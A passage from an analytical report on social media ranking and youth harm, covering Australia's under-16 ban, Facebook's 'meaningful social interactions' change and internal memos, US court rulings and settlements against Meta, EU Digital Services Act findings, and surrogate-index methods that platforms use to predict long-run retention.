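Researchers at the University of Newcastle in Australia surveyed 408 adolescents aged 12 to 17 before the country's social media ban for under-16s and three months after it took effect. According to Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026), more than 85% of under-16s were still using restricted platforms. About two thirds of participants had encountered an age check, which most often asked them to state their age or supply a photo. Between 15% and 19% reported using fake accounts,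 and between 9% and 29% reported using someone else's account.

Daily use stayed level among 12- and 13-year-olds, fell slightly among 14- and 15-year-olds, and rose among those over 16. Since use normally increases with age, the rise in the older group suggests that the law may have slightly limited use among younger teenagers, but the sample is too small to establish this.

News reports at the end of July gave a similar account. *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far* (Holt, 2026) adds that nearly 22% of children were on Pinterest and that their use of AI chatbots hadn't clearly changed. *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (iTnews, 2026) reports that the government defended the law by comparing it to a minimum drinking age.

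These early findings are about use, not mental health, and a change in mental health would be very hard to detect at this level of compliance. If 15% of under-16s stopped using the platforms and each improved by 0.1 SD, the average would rise by 0.015 SD. By the earlier rule of thumb, detecting that would take about 71,000 people per group. The Newcastle researchers expect that the law's full impact may take years to emerge. Even then, studies of the law would test the effect of access to the platforms, not the effect of how they rank content.

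## Internal documents and court cases

Most evidence about what people inside these companies knew comes from documents that employees leaked or that the companies had to hand over in lawsuits. One of the fullest public records concerns a change Facebook, whose parent company is now called Meta, made to its News Feed in January 2018.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced that the feed would favour interaction with friends and family over passive viewing, which research had linked to lower wellbeing. He expected the change to reduce the time people spent on Facebook. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) used internal documents to describe a second motive. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017, people were writing fewer posts of their own, and staff feared that users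 would eventually leave.

Facebook called its new goal "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, and measured it with points.

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, reshare without text, or reply to an invitation | 5 |
| Significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP | 30 |

Multipliers then raised or lowered the points depending on whether the people involved were friends, strangers or members of the same group. The scale gave an angry comment as many points as a kind one. In the fall of 2018, BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained to Facebook about the success of a BuzzFeed post called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying". The post had 16,000 comments, many from people criticizing BuzzFeed or arguing about race. If half of the comments counted as significant, that half alone would have earned the post 240,000 points before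 multipliers, the same as 240,000 likes.

Facebook built the first version in little more than a month, according to an internal note described in a CNN report that KEYT carried. A spokeswoman told CNN that the company had tested several versions and that it wasn't a "sea change", since the ranking already considered likes, comments and shares.

### What Facebook's staff reported

Some staff had worried about the weights before 2018. Merrill and Oremus (2021) revealed in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* that Facebook had made an emoji reaction, including the angry face, worth five likes in 2017. The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight* quotes one employee's warning that this could fill feeds with more controversial than agreeable content.

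The 2018 change worked by Facebook's own measures. In tests that August, people spent less time on the platform, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but the decline in comments slowed and the number of daily users mostly improved. That summer, Facebook's data scientists repeatedly surveyed users and found that many thought their feeds had got worse. Users found posts from close friends more meaningful, but the extra reshares and comments outweighed this benefit.

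These surveys support the proxy explanation. At about the time the engagement figures improved, users could say that their feeds had got worse, so Facebook didn't need a longer test to learn this.

The effect on publishers and politicians took longer to appear. In April 2019, two Facebook researchers reported that a Polish party's social media team estimated the new ranking had led it to increase its share of negative posts from 50% to 80%. Spanish parties said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and Facebook heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India. An outside report that year, described by Nieman Lab (2021), found that the change had pushed up articles on divisive topics such as abortion, religion and guns.

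An ordinary A/B test would miss most of this because both groups see what the publishers write. The delay explanation therefore applies to part of the harm, although Facebook knew about it within about 15 months.

The complaints are better evidence than a rise in angry posts alone, because the people writing the posts explained why they had changed them. But these people also had reasons to blame the algorithm. BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen 13% in the first half of 2018, and a party that attacks its opponents may prefer to say that Facebook made it do so. Hagey and Horwitz also cite a 43% rise in insults and threats on Spanish political pages, but the count begins after the clashes over Catalan independence in fall 2017, and those clashes could explain the rise on their own.

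The memos are also much better evidence of how the ranking changes affected posts than of how they affected readers. Facebook's 2018 survey of 100,000 people found no effect of the changes on general wellbeing, and company spokesman Andy Stone pointed out that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed.

### Fixes that Facebook adopted and refused

Facebook's data scientists traced part of the problem to "downstream MSI", which moved a post up in the ranking if the system predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it. Suppose Ana has little interest in a political rumour, but her cousins would argue about it if she shared it. Downstream MSI would place the rumour higher in Ana's feed because of the comments the system expected from her cousins.

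In early tests on civic and health posts, reducing this boost helped limit false content, and Facebook made the change for those subjects in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, then proposed extending it to other subjects. She wrote in an April 2020 memo that Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

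In August 2021 Facebook said it was expanding tests that put less weight on predicted comments and shares for political content. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that for sensitive subjects the downsides of relying on engagement had outweighed the benefits. Facebook also eventually cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero, which had no effect on engagement, according to *Facebook prioritized ‘angry’ emoji reaction posts in news feeds*.

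Stepanov's memo is unusually strong evidence for the incentive explanation. Staff had tested a fix, the chief executive had heard about it, and a dated record gives his reason for not applying it more widely. But the memo is one employee's account of a meeting, and it doesn't show how much Zuckerberg was protecting revenue and how much he still believed that MSI measured something good for users, a belief his staff had by then been disputing for almost two years.

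By contrast, if removing the angry reaction's weight did not reduce engagement, Facebook had little commercial reason to keep that weight for so long. The company may not have known that engagement would hold steady until it tried the change.

### Project Mercury

In November 2025, lawyers for American school districts suing Meta, Google, TikTok and Snapchat filed a brief describing Project Mercury. According to the brief, as reported in Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025), Meta's scientists worked with the survey company Nielsen in 2020 to study the effects of leaving Facebook. People who stopped using it for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison.

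According to the filing, Meta then called off further work and internally blamed the result on the "existing media narrative" about the company. One researcher insisted the study did show a causal effect on social comparison. Another employee worried that keeping quiet would be like tobacco companies hiding what they knew about cigarettes. The lawyers also allege that Meta told Congress it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls.

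Stone replied that Meta had stopped the study because its method was flawed. In later posts described by Fast Company, he said the study had failed to overcome "expectation effects". Firstpost quotes him as saying that people who believed Facebook was bad for them felt better when they stopped using it.

This objection is reasonable, and critics also raise it against the published deactivation experiments. But those experiments, including the much larger one that Meta ran with academics in the same year, also found that people felt slightly better after leaving Facebook. Project Mercury was therefore probably right about the direction of the effect, even if its method was flawed. Meta also gave the academics control over the larger study, which counts against the idea that it was determined to hide all such results.

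Project Mercury matters mostly as evidence of what Meta knew. Participants left the whole platform for a week, so the study can't isolate the effect of ranking. It also measured an average effect for people who left Facebook, not the harm to teenage girls on Instagram, so it doesn't by itself prove that Meta's alleged statement to Congress was false. But it does show that Meta had a method it could have used to look for such harm.

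The documents behind the filing weren't public when it appeared, and Meta asked the court to strike them. Stone accused the plaintiffs of cherry-picking quotes. One quote came from a Meta researcher who wrote "IG is a drug", and a colleague replied that they were basically pushers. But the researcher testified that the comments were sarcastic, according to Briefly's *Meta allegedly buried internal research on social media harms*.

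After Babel's *Mountains of Evidence* introduces a catalogue of 31 internal Meta studies, which lets readers look beyond isolated quotes. Haidt and Rausch consider the deactivation experiment the most incriminating. However, the studies came to light through whistleblowers and lawsuits, and whistleblowers and plaintiffs' lawyers have little reason to disclose studies that found no harm. Although the catalogue can show that Meta's staff found evidence of harm on many occasions, readers can't use it to work out what share of Meta's research found any.

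### The Los Angeles verdict

On March 25, 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had been negligent in designing or operating their platforms. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman, said that using social media as a child had addicted her and worsened her mental health (Fortune, 2026). The jury awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta to pay 70% (Michigan Public, *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial*, 2026).

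The jurors had to decide whether the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in harming her. In a civil case, they only have to think this more likely than not. A juror who thinks the claim is 60% likely to be true should therefore find for the plaintiff, even though a scientist with the same confidence would ask for another study. California also requires only nine of twelve jurors to agree. Ten did in this case, according to the plaintiff's lawyers, as cited by MLex.

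The jury also judged what happened to one person, so its verdict is compatible with the small average effects in the experiments. The verdict doesn't show how many other people the platforms have harmed, or how much of the harm came from the ranking rather than the rest of the apps' design.

Jurors also found that both companies had acted with malice, the Daily Journal reported. This finding bears more directly on the incentive explanation because malice in California can mean knowingly disregarding other people's safety. A plaintiff must prove it by "clear and convincing" evidence, a higher standard than the one for negligence.

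### New Mexico's case against Meta

A New Mexico jury had ruled against Meta the day before, on a different question. The state accused the company of misleading the public about its platforms' risks. The judge told jurors to count the people under 18 who had used a platform because Meta hadn't properly informed them of the alleged risks, or who wouldn't have used it if they had known. The jury counted 75,000 violations and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million. The jury didn't have to find that social media had made anyone depressed, because the case was about what Meta had told people.

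Judge Bryan Biedscheid then held a second trial, without a jury, on whether Meta had created a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with a right shared by the whole public. He ruled in August that it had, and ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund, most of it for treating young people. His reasons and orders are in the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026). Meta said it would appeal, according to Fox Business' *New Mexico court orders Meta to pay $567M, overhaul teen protections*.

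The judgment draws on several records of what Meta's staff knew. Witnesses described a 2018 report in which staff called autoplay, endless scroll and unimportant notifications "addictive-like". According to an August 2022 presentation, 18.3% of Instagram's weekly teenage users showed signs of problematic use, and 7.4% used it when most people would be asleep. In June 2023, Meta's researchers noted that engagement played an especially large part in ranking for teenagers.

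Arvind Narayanan, who testified as an expert on social media algorithms, said that Meta commonly ran very short experiments and could measure long-term value instead. His testimony is some of the most direct evidence for the delay explanation, because a company that mostly runs short tests will miss slow effects whatever it measures. A slide from May 2020 fits his description, with an arrow from fewer notifications to fewer sessions and another from fewer sessions to less time spent. Facebook's year-long notification test, described earlier, eventually found the opposite.

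### The expert evidence in New Mexico

Three of Meta's expert witnesses, Laurence Steinberg, Randy Auerbach and Michael Baiocchi, testified that scientific studies don't definitively establish that social media harms mental health. In 2023, a committee of the US National Academies had reached a similar conclusion about the adolescent population as a whole. Biedscheid thought the witnesses' analysis was too restrictive and preferred to weigh all the evidence together, including testimony from doctors and teachers.

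The two sides were partly answering different questions. Under New Mexico's rules, a cause must be a significant link in bringing about a harm, but it needn't be the only explanation. Someone can believe without contradiction that the science is unsettled and that Meta has probably contributed to the state's problems. A judge also has to rule on the evidence available and can't wait for more, as a scientist can.

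The critics' complaint has more force against the numbers that the judge accepted. Zachary Ward, an expert for the state, estimated that 26% of young people in New Mexico with symptoms of depression wouldn't have them without social media. One standard formula for an estimate of this kind is

share of cases caused = share of cases exposed × (R − 1) ÷ R

where R is how many times more common the symptoms are among people who were exposed. In the state's 2023 survey, high school students who used social media more than once an hour were 36% more likely to have symptoms of depression than those who used it less often, so R is 1.36. If 60% of the students with symptoms used it that often, the formula attributes 16% of cases to such heavy use.

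The answer is right only if heavy use caused the entire difference. Ward adjusted for other differences recorded in the survey and reviewed the medical literature. But a survey from a single year can't show whether heavy use or the symptoms came first, and studies that follow children over time have produced conflicting results on this question.

The state's own trend is another reason for caution. Persistent sadness or hopelessness was 16% more common among New Mexico's high school students in 2023 than in 2013. If social media caused 26% of the cases in 2023, the rate without it would have been about 14% below the 2013 level. That could be true, since teenagers already used social media in 2013 and other conditions may have improved. Major depressive episodes among the state's young people more than doubled over the same decade, which makes Ward's estimate easier to believe.

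The ruling rests only partly on Ward's figures. Biedscheid wrote that even without such percentages, features that display popularity and encourage use at all hours would very probably increase anxiety, depression and loss of sleep. That judgment is plausible, but it covers the design as a whole, and few experiments have tested those features separately.

### Why the judge left the ranking alone

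Biedscheid found that autoplay, infinite scroll and algorithmic recommendations help make adolescents' use compulsive, yet he ordered no changes to them. These features determine how people see other users' posts, so he thought an order could violate the First Amendment and Section 230, the US law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. Meta's competitors, over which he had no power, also use these features.

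Biedscheid also objected to the state's proposals for the algorithm, which he called vague and impossible to measure. Meta's lawyers had compared the case to one against a polluting factory, where a court may stop the pollution but not shut the factory. Biedscheid adopted the comparison and said the proposals would be like putting the factory in receivership.

The judge did limit features that are less closely tied to content, such as notifications and like counts, and capped minors' use of Facebook and Instagram at a combined 90 hours a month, or about three hours a day. The cap mainly affects the heaviest users. According to trial evidence, the top 1% of New Mexico's teenagers by time on Facebook spent at least 290 minutes a day there. PBS reports that critics think the ruling left some of the most harmful parts of the design untouched.

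### The August settlement

On August 18, 2026, the trial in a case brought by four other states began in Oakland, California. Eight days later, Meta announced a settlement with 52 attorneys general, from 48 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. *Meta's Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) reports that Texas has a separate agreement, which is probably why the California Attorney General counts 51. Meta denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing, according to *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026).

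Meta (2026) puts the cost of the settlement at about $18 billion over ten years. The settlement needed a judge's approval, and its design terms differ from those in New Mexico.

| Feature for users under 18 | New Mexico order | August settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Time on Facebook and Instagram | 90 hours a month at most | Two hours a day by default; turning this off needs a parent's permission |
| Night | No push notifications from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. | Apps blocked from midnight to 6 a.m. by default |
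| School hours | No push notifications from 8 a.m. to 3 p.m. | Notifications muted from 8 a.m. to 3 p.m. by default |
| Like counts | Hidden by default | Hidden by default |
| Autoplay | No change ordered | Teenagers can turn it off, and parents can require this |
| Ranking | No change ordered | Teenagers can choose a feed that isn't personalized, and parents can require this |

Both sets of notification rules exempt some messages, and the settlement's time limits don't apply to direct messaging. Teenagers will also get a prompt after every 15 minutes of continuous use.

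Engagement ranking stays on unless a teenager or parent changes the setting. Meetali Jain of Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group, told Bansal and Hendrix that the settlement relies too much on parents and should instead confront default algorithms designed to keep children on the platforms. Jennifer King of Stanford noted that the settlement doesn't address infinite scroll.

Meta argues that teenagers who reach a limit on one app will just move to another. The 2020 experiment provides some support for this, since people who cut back on Instagram spent all the time they saved on other apps. The settlement therefore holds back about $5.3 billion until YouTube and TikTok adopt similar limits and make matching payments. If they do, Meta's limit falls to one hour a day for each app. The withheld money gives the states a financial reason to pursue Meta's rivals.

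A settlement doesn't establish what a company knew, since settling can be cheaper or safer than continuing a trial. But the timing of Meta's changes is relevant to the incentive explanation. Biedscheid noted that Meta had significantly improved its protections for adolescents during the New Mexico case. Instagram had also tested hiding like counts before a court order and a settlement made hidden counts the default for minors. The test found only a small benefit, so this is a better example of a company acting under legal pressure than of one withholding an important remedy.

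The settlement may also produce better evidence about delayed effects. Most of its terms last ten years, and Meta must share data from consenting users with a new independent research foundation. The Free Speech Center reports that Florida stayed out because its attorney general thought the deal was too lenient. If Meta doesn't extend the new limits to Florida, researchers could compare teenagers there with those in neighbouring Georgia and Alabama before and after the change. This would test all the limits together, though, and researchers could learn little about ranking unless many teenagers switched feeds. The public may also learn little from the independent audits of Meta's compliance, because the states will apparently have to keep the reports confidential, according to Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute.

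### The European Commission's preliminary findings

European regulators have been more willing to challenge the ranking itself. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their design creates. In February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had broken the act. SCL's *European Commission says TikTok’s addictive design breaches DSA* (2026) lists the features at issue as infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and a highly personalized recommender system. Negreiro and Anaç (2026), in *Addictive design on online platforms*, describe this as the first enforcement action aimed at a platform's harmful architecture. Earlier actions concerned illegal content, data protection or competition. TikTok strongly rejected the accusations. It could be fined up to 6% of its global turnover, according to Tamsut (2026),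 in *EU says TikTok's 'addictive design' harms children*.

On July 10, the European Commission announced a similar preliminary finding about Instagram and Facebook (*Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach*, 2026). It wants Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, introduce effective breaks and make the recommender system less focused on engagement. In a statement quoted by Country News (2026), Meta mentioned a tool that can cap daily screen time at 15 minutes and said it would keep working with the Commission.

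Both findings are preliminary, and the European Commission says they don't determine the outcome. Meta can examine the Commission's files and reply before any decision. A separate investigation into whether Meta's recommender systems draw minors into "rabbit holes" is still open.

The Commission's case rests largely on the charge that the companies didn't adequately assess the risks of their designs. The Commission can prove this without showing how many people the designs have harmed, so a final decision against Meta or TikTok wouldn't settle that question. But the decision could help researchers settle it if the companies had to run longer tests to satisfy the regulator.

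The Commission would also have to decide what counts as a less engagement-focused recommender. Biedscheid rejected New Mexico's proposals partly because he saw no objective way to measure whether Meta was complying. Meta's engineers would face a similar problem, because they would have to choose what else to rank by if the feed relied less on predicted clicks and comments.

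## Predicting long-run retention from early signals

Measuring whether a new ranking keeps people coming back for six months takes six months. Sigerson and colleagues report that platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run at least 10,000 experiments a year, so few tests can last that long. Companies therefore use surrogates, early measurements that predict a later outcome. Cancer researchers do the same when they judge a drug by whether tumours shrink, because survival takes too long to observe.

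### The surrogate index

Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, explain how to combine several surrogates into one prediction. The method needs two sets of data. One consists of past records that contain both the early measurements and the long-run outcome. The other is a new randomized test, in which the company knows who got the change and has the early measurements, but doesn't have the long-run outcome yet. The company uses the past records to work out how the early measurements predict the outcome, then applies that relationship to the new test. In the simplest version, with two surrogates,

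predicted long-run effect = b₁ × (effect on surrogate 1) + b₂ × (effect on surrogate 2)

The b's come from the past records and the effects come from the test.

Random assignment makes the early effects trustworthy, but the prediction depends on two more conditions. Under "surrogacy", the change affects the long-run outcome only through the surrogates. Among similar people with the same early measurements, knowing who got the change must not help predict the long-run outcome. Under "comparability", the same early measurements must predict the same long-run outcome in the past records and in the new test. A company can't check either condition with these data alone, because neither the past records nor the new test contains both the change and the long-run outcome.

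Athey and colleagues tried the method on a Californian job-training programme with nine years of follow-up data. They treated Riverside as the new test and three other locations as the past records. In Riverside, the programme actually raised average employment over the nine years by 6.4 percentage points.

| Early data used | Average effect so far | Predicted nine-year effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 quarter | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
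| 3 quarters | 10.4 points | 4.2 points |
| 6 quarters | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| 12 quarters | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |

The programme's benefits faded, so the early effect predicted the later one poorly. The index came close after six quarters but was badly wrong after one. Nobody could have known that six were enough without the nine years of data, so Athey and colleagues suggest building a library of surrogates that have worked in earlier studies.

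In *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023) compared predictions with actual results in nine long trials from development economics. The predictions tended to be too low.

### An example in which the index gets the sign wrong

In a hypothetical example, a company's past records show that

visits in month six = 2 + 0.8 × visits in the first two weeks

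The company tests sending extra notifications. In the first two weeks, people who get them make 11 visits on average, compared with 10 in the control group. The index predicts a gain of 0.8 visits in month six, so the company launches the change.

By month six, people in the control group average 10 visits. One in ten people who got the extra notifications has deleted the app in irritation, and the rest average 10.5 visits. The notification group's overall average is 0.9 × 10.5, or 9.45, so the true effect is a loss of 0.55 visits per person.

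Surrogacy failed because the notifications irritated users, which affected their later visits but wasn't captured by the count of early visits. It also failed because an extra visit in the past records usually came from someone who wanted to open the app, while in the test it often came from someone responding to a notification.

A second surrogate can help. Suppose that after two weeks, the share of people who have switched off notifications is 6 percentage points higher in the test group than in the control group. Suppose also that in the past records, such people made 8 fewer visits in month six than others with the same number of early visits. If the weight on early visits stays at 0.8, the prediction falls to 0.8 − 0.06 × 8, or 0.32. This is closer to the truth but still has the wrong sign, because many people become irritated only later. Athey and colleagues give a similar example about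 clickbait advertisements. Clicks may predict purchases when advertisements are informative, but clickbait raises clicks without making anyone want the product. Adding time spent on the seller's site as a second surrogate would probably reduce the error.

Companies face a version of the notification problem. One participant in the workshop that Sigerson and colleagues describe warned of "metric gaming". If engagement at 7 days has predicted engagement at 60 days, a team could raise the 7-day number by sending everyone a notification every seven days, but that number would then no longer predict engagement at 60 days.

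Past records can also be misleading when nobody is gaming anything. People with a lot of free time visit often in both their first week and their sixth month, so an extra early visit appears to cause more later visits than it does. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) adapts the method for cases like this, in which an unmeasured factor affects both early and later visits.

For this reason, many people at the workshop preferred to learn the relationship from past experiments. But chance can create a false relationship there too. If one group happens to contain keener users, its early and late visits will both be higher, even if both groups used the same product. Analysts can avoid this by randomly splitting each experiment's users in half, then measuring the early effect in one half and the long-run effect in the other.

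A more serious problem for predicting delayed harm is that the index captures only what a change has done to people by the time the company measures the surrogates, as *Inferring the Long-Term Causal Effects of Long-Term Treatments from Short-Term Experiments* (2023) points out. A new ranking stays in place and continues to affect people after that. In an experiment with a seven-week treatment, *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (2023) found that the standard index gave estimates far below the true effect. A company that relied on the index would be most likely to underestimate effects that build up slowly, which are the ones it needs the index to predict.

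### How well the method worked at Netflix

The Netflix comparison mentioned earlier, in which early and later conclusions agreed about 95% of the time, is the largest published check of the method on a platform. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) used a measure from each person's first 14 days to predict its average over 63 days, for 1,098 groups in tests of personalization algorithms.

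The 95% agreement is less impressive than it sounds because about 79% of groups showed no significant effect after 63 days. An analyst who always answered "no effect" would have been right that often. The first 14 days also make up 22% of the 63-day average, which guarantees some agreement. The published percentages are also slightly inconsistent. The index showed no significant effect in about 86.5% of groups, so it must have disagreed with the full result in at least 7.5% of them, more than the 5% implied by the reported agreement.

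Looking at which changes Netflix would have launched is more informative. Of the changes the index favoured, 79% were significantly better after 63 days, and none were significantly worse. But the index identified only 65% of the changes the full test would have supported. Zhang and colleagues think this is a good trade because two-week tests could let Netflix run up to four times as many experiments, and it would need only about 53% more to make up for the good changes it missed. This assumes that extra tests cost almost nothing and that the additional ideas are as good as the existing ones.

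*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) reports another success, with revenue over 18 months as the outcome. After the first month, the index's estimates were indistinguishable from those based on what customers eventually did. These results suggest the method can work well when the new change resembles earlier ones. They are weaker evidence that it works for a new kind of feature, and Sigerson and colleagues warn against applying an index learned from notification tests to a ranking change.

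### Using the predictions to rank

A company can also use such predictions in its ranking. Prediction errors then matter more, because training pushes the system toward whatever raises the surrogate, including items that raise it without improving retention.

In *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems* (2022), Wang, Sharma and colleagues at Google tried to predict long-run retention from early signals on an unnamed platform with billions of users. They followed 2 million occasional visitors. After five months, only 2.3% had become frequent visitors, and the change typically took about 14 weeks. A system that waited for this change would have very little to learn from and would get it very late.

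So the researchers looked for behaviour that distinguished those 2.3% from the rest. They tested five kinds:

- consuming content on varied topics
- returning to the same item
- watching or reading a large part of an item
- coming back repeatedly to the same topics
- revisiting particular pages, such as the home page, sooner

They used the behaviours that best predicted frequent visits as rewards in reinforcement learning. They report that in live experiments this improved long-term experience, by which they mean how often people visit.

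Spotify took a narrower approach to podcasts. *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (Maystre, Russo and Zhao, 2023) compares measuring one recommendation's effect on months of app use to measuring one unhealthy meal's effect on lifetime health. Spotify's system instead predicts how much a person will listen to a particular show over about 60 days. It combines the chance that the person tries the show with a "stickiness" model's estimate of how trying it would change later listening.

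Suppose 10% of people try a celebrity interview show when Spotify recommends it, and they each listen for another 20 minutes over the next two months. Only 4% try a history series, but they each listen for another 200 minutes. Ranking by first plays would put the interview show ahead, even though the history series averages 8 minutes of later listening per recommendation, compared with 2 for the interview show.

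In one A/B test, this method increased listening from recommendations by 81% over 60 days among the people it affected, though this doesn't mean they listened to 81% more audio in total. A larger experiment also found significant improvements across the app. The system needs data on how people have listened to a show. For items with little history, *Impatient Bandits* (2025) treats early signals as imperfect indicators of the later reward.

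Pinterest's engineers also looked for signals among people who rarely visited. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* describes a study of people who had been active on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks. About 4% of them became active on at least three days in each of the next two weeks. After the engineers controlled for how many Pins each person had seen, clicking on many Pins predicted a lower chance of becoming this active, while saving Pins and exploring related ones predicted a higher chance.

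Pinterest engineers added "downstream rewards" to the ranking, which give a Pin credit for what the user does later in the session. Rewarding later saves, downloads and similar actions raised the number of weekly users by about 0.1%. The home feed tests ran for three or four weeks, so the evidence for "long-term" retention covers about a month.

Another of Pinterest's rewards shows why longer tests are still necessary. The engineers penalized Pins that people opened and abandoned within a second. Overall home feed results improved, but longer measurement showed engagement and retention falling among less regular users. For these users, a look of just over half a second often led to a save or another useful action. The engineers lowered the cut-off to half a second, and a month-long test then showed positive trends for both regular and less regular users.

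Researchers at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform, used reinforcement learning to increase return visits. They treated recommendation as a Markov decision process, a model in which each choice affects the conditions for the next. *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports the retention gain as 0.053% to 0.063%. If these are relative increases, Kuaishou gained about 530 to 630 returning users for every million it would have had anyway.

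### Clicks that people regret

Zou and colleagues' own method is simpler. They define "tolerance" as continuing with something after realizing it isn't what you wanted. For example, someone opens a video, finds it dull and watches a little more before giving up, but the system records the click as a success. In their survey of Chinese internet users, recruited mainly through a site for software developers, 59% said such experiences left them frustrated or feeling they had wasted their time.

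The researchers changed how a Chinese video platform's ranking model learned from these clicks. When a person watched a smaller share of a video than they usually did, one version of the model treated the click as a sign of no interest, and the other treated it as a sign of weak interest. The researchers ran two seven-day tests of each version, with 80,000 people in each treatment group.

| How the model treated short views | Next-day retention | Time on the platform |
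|---|---|---|
| No interest, first test | +0.67% | −1.18% |
| No interest, second test | +0.36% | −1.28% |
| Weak interest, first test | +0.15% | +0.03% |
| Weak interest, second test | +0.58% | −1.77% |

The often-quoted gain of 0.67% is the largest of four results, which average 0.44%. The daily figures ranged from −1.82% to +2.70%, so none of the four gains is clearly distinguishable from chance by itself. But retention was higher than in the control group on 21 of the 28 days, which makes it unlikely that all the gains were due to chance.

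The tests also show that retention and time spent can move in opposite directions. A company that judged this change by time spent would probably have rejected it. However, next-day return is a short-run outcome. Zou and colleagues say they couldn't run longer tests because changes in the business and competition might have affected the results.

### The case for retention as a measure of benefit

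All these systems use return visits, or behaviour that predicts them, as evidence that people are getting something worthwhile. Wang and colleagues explicitly assume that people will come back more often as their experience improves.

There is some evidence for this. Sigerson and colleagues describe an experiment in which Bing deliberately gave people less relevant results. People put more effort into refining their searches, and they gradually came back less often. A company that counted searches might have mistaken the worse results for an improvement, but the drop in retention revealed the problem. With Pinterest's revised penalty, people came back at least as often and hid or reported Pins at a lower rate.

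Saig and Rosenfeld (2023), in *Learning to Suggest Breaks*, model why a company interested in long-run engagement might avoid wearing people out. In their model,

next visit rate = current visit rate × (1 − a + b × z)

In this model, a is people's natural tendency to drift away, b is the pull of good recommendations, and z is their current interest, from 0 to 1. Interest falls with heavy use and recovers with rest. If a is 0.1 and b is 0.3, people visit more and more often while z is above one third, and less and less often once it drops below that. Suggesting a break reduces engagement now but lets interest recover, which for some users raises engagement in the long run.

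The model's case for retention depends heavily on its assumptions. Saig and Rosenfeld assume that b rises with how highly people rate the recommendations, which means people return more often when they think the recommendations are better. We therefore can't use the model to learn whether people also return to things they would rather avoid.

### The case against

Zou and colleagues acknowledge that people may come back out of habit or compulsion, or because they lack alternatives. The experiments described earlier make this plausible. Most people offered a tool to limit their own use chose to restrict apps they kept returning to, and people paid to leave Facebook felt slightly better on average. Many young people stay on Instagram or TikTok even though they would pay for everyone to leave.

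Facebook's 2018 ranking change is the most direct counterexample. It was a success if judged by retention alone, but many users thought it had made their feeds worse.

Spotify's system raises a subtler problem because it is designed to create listening habits but measures how much people listen, not how satisfied they are. Maystre and colleagues describe these habits as satisfying, which seems plausible for a weekly history podcast. But the system would give the same credit to a show that someone plays every night because he can't sleep without it.

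Retention also depends most on people who are close to leaving. Suppose a platform has 1,000 daily users, and 50 of them would leave if the feed got slightly worse. A change that pleases those 50 raises retention even if it makes the other 950 a little worse off, because the 950 come back anyway. The people with the weakest self-control or the fewest alternatives are likely to be among the 950. Google and Pinterest both identified their signals by studying how occasional visitors became frequent ones. That is little evidence of whether daily visitors would benefit from visiting more.

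Retention is still useful despite these objections. A fall in retention is good evidence that something has gone wrong, as at Bing, unless people are leaving because the product has helped them stop. A rise is much weaker evidence of benefit because it has more possible explanations. Retention is probably more reliable for a search engine or a podcast app, which people can easily replace, than for a social network that all their friends use.

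The surrogate index can therefore help with the delay explanation but not with the proxy explanation. If retention is the wrong measure, predicting it sooner only helps the company pursue it faster. But the method can also be used to predict other outcomes. A company could ask a large sample of users about their sleep or mood now and a year later, find out which early behaviour predicts a decline, and use that to judge new rankings. The same conditions would apply, so the company would still need some year-long tests to check the predictions.

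The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025) argues that platforms should base any prediction of long-term value on what users, or a representative sample of them, have explicitly said they want. It says widespread regret or loss of self-control is a sign that a platform is failing its users, and recommends outside surveys to check for both.

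## Surveys of what users value, and ranking by the answers

A company can ask users what they want instead of inferring it from whether they come back. Answers take longer to collect than clicks and are far scarcer, but they can differ a good deal from what the clicks suggest.

### What Twitter users said about their own feeds

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 Americans who used Twitter at least a few times a week. A browser extension copied the first ten tweets from each person's engagement-ranked feed and hid them until the survey began. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order. For each tweet, they judged the author's emotions, reported their own, and said whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it.

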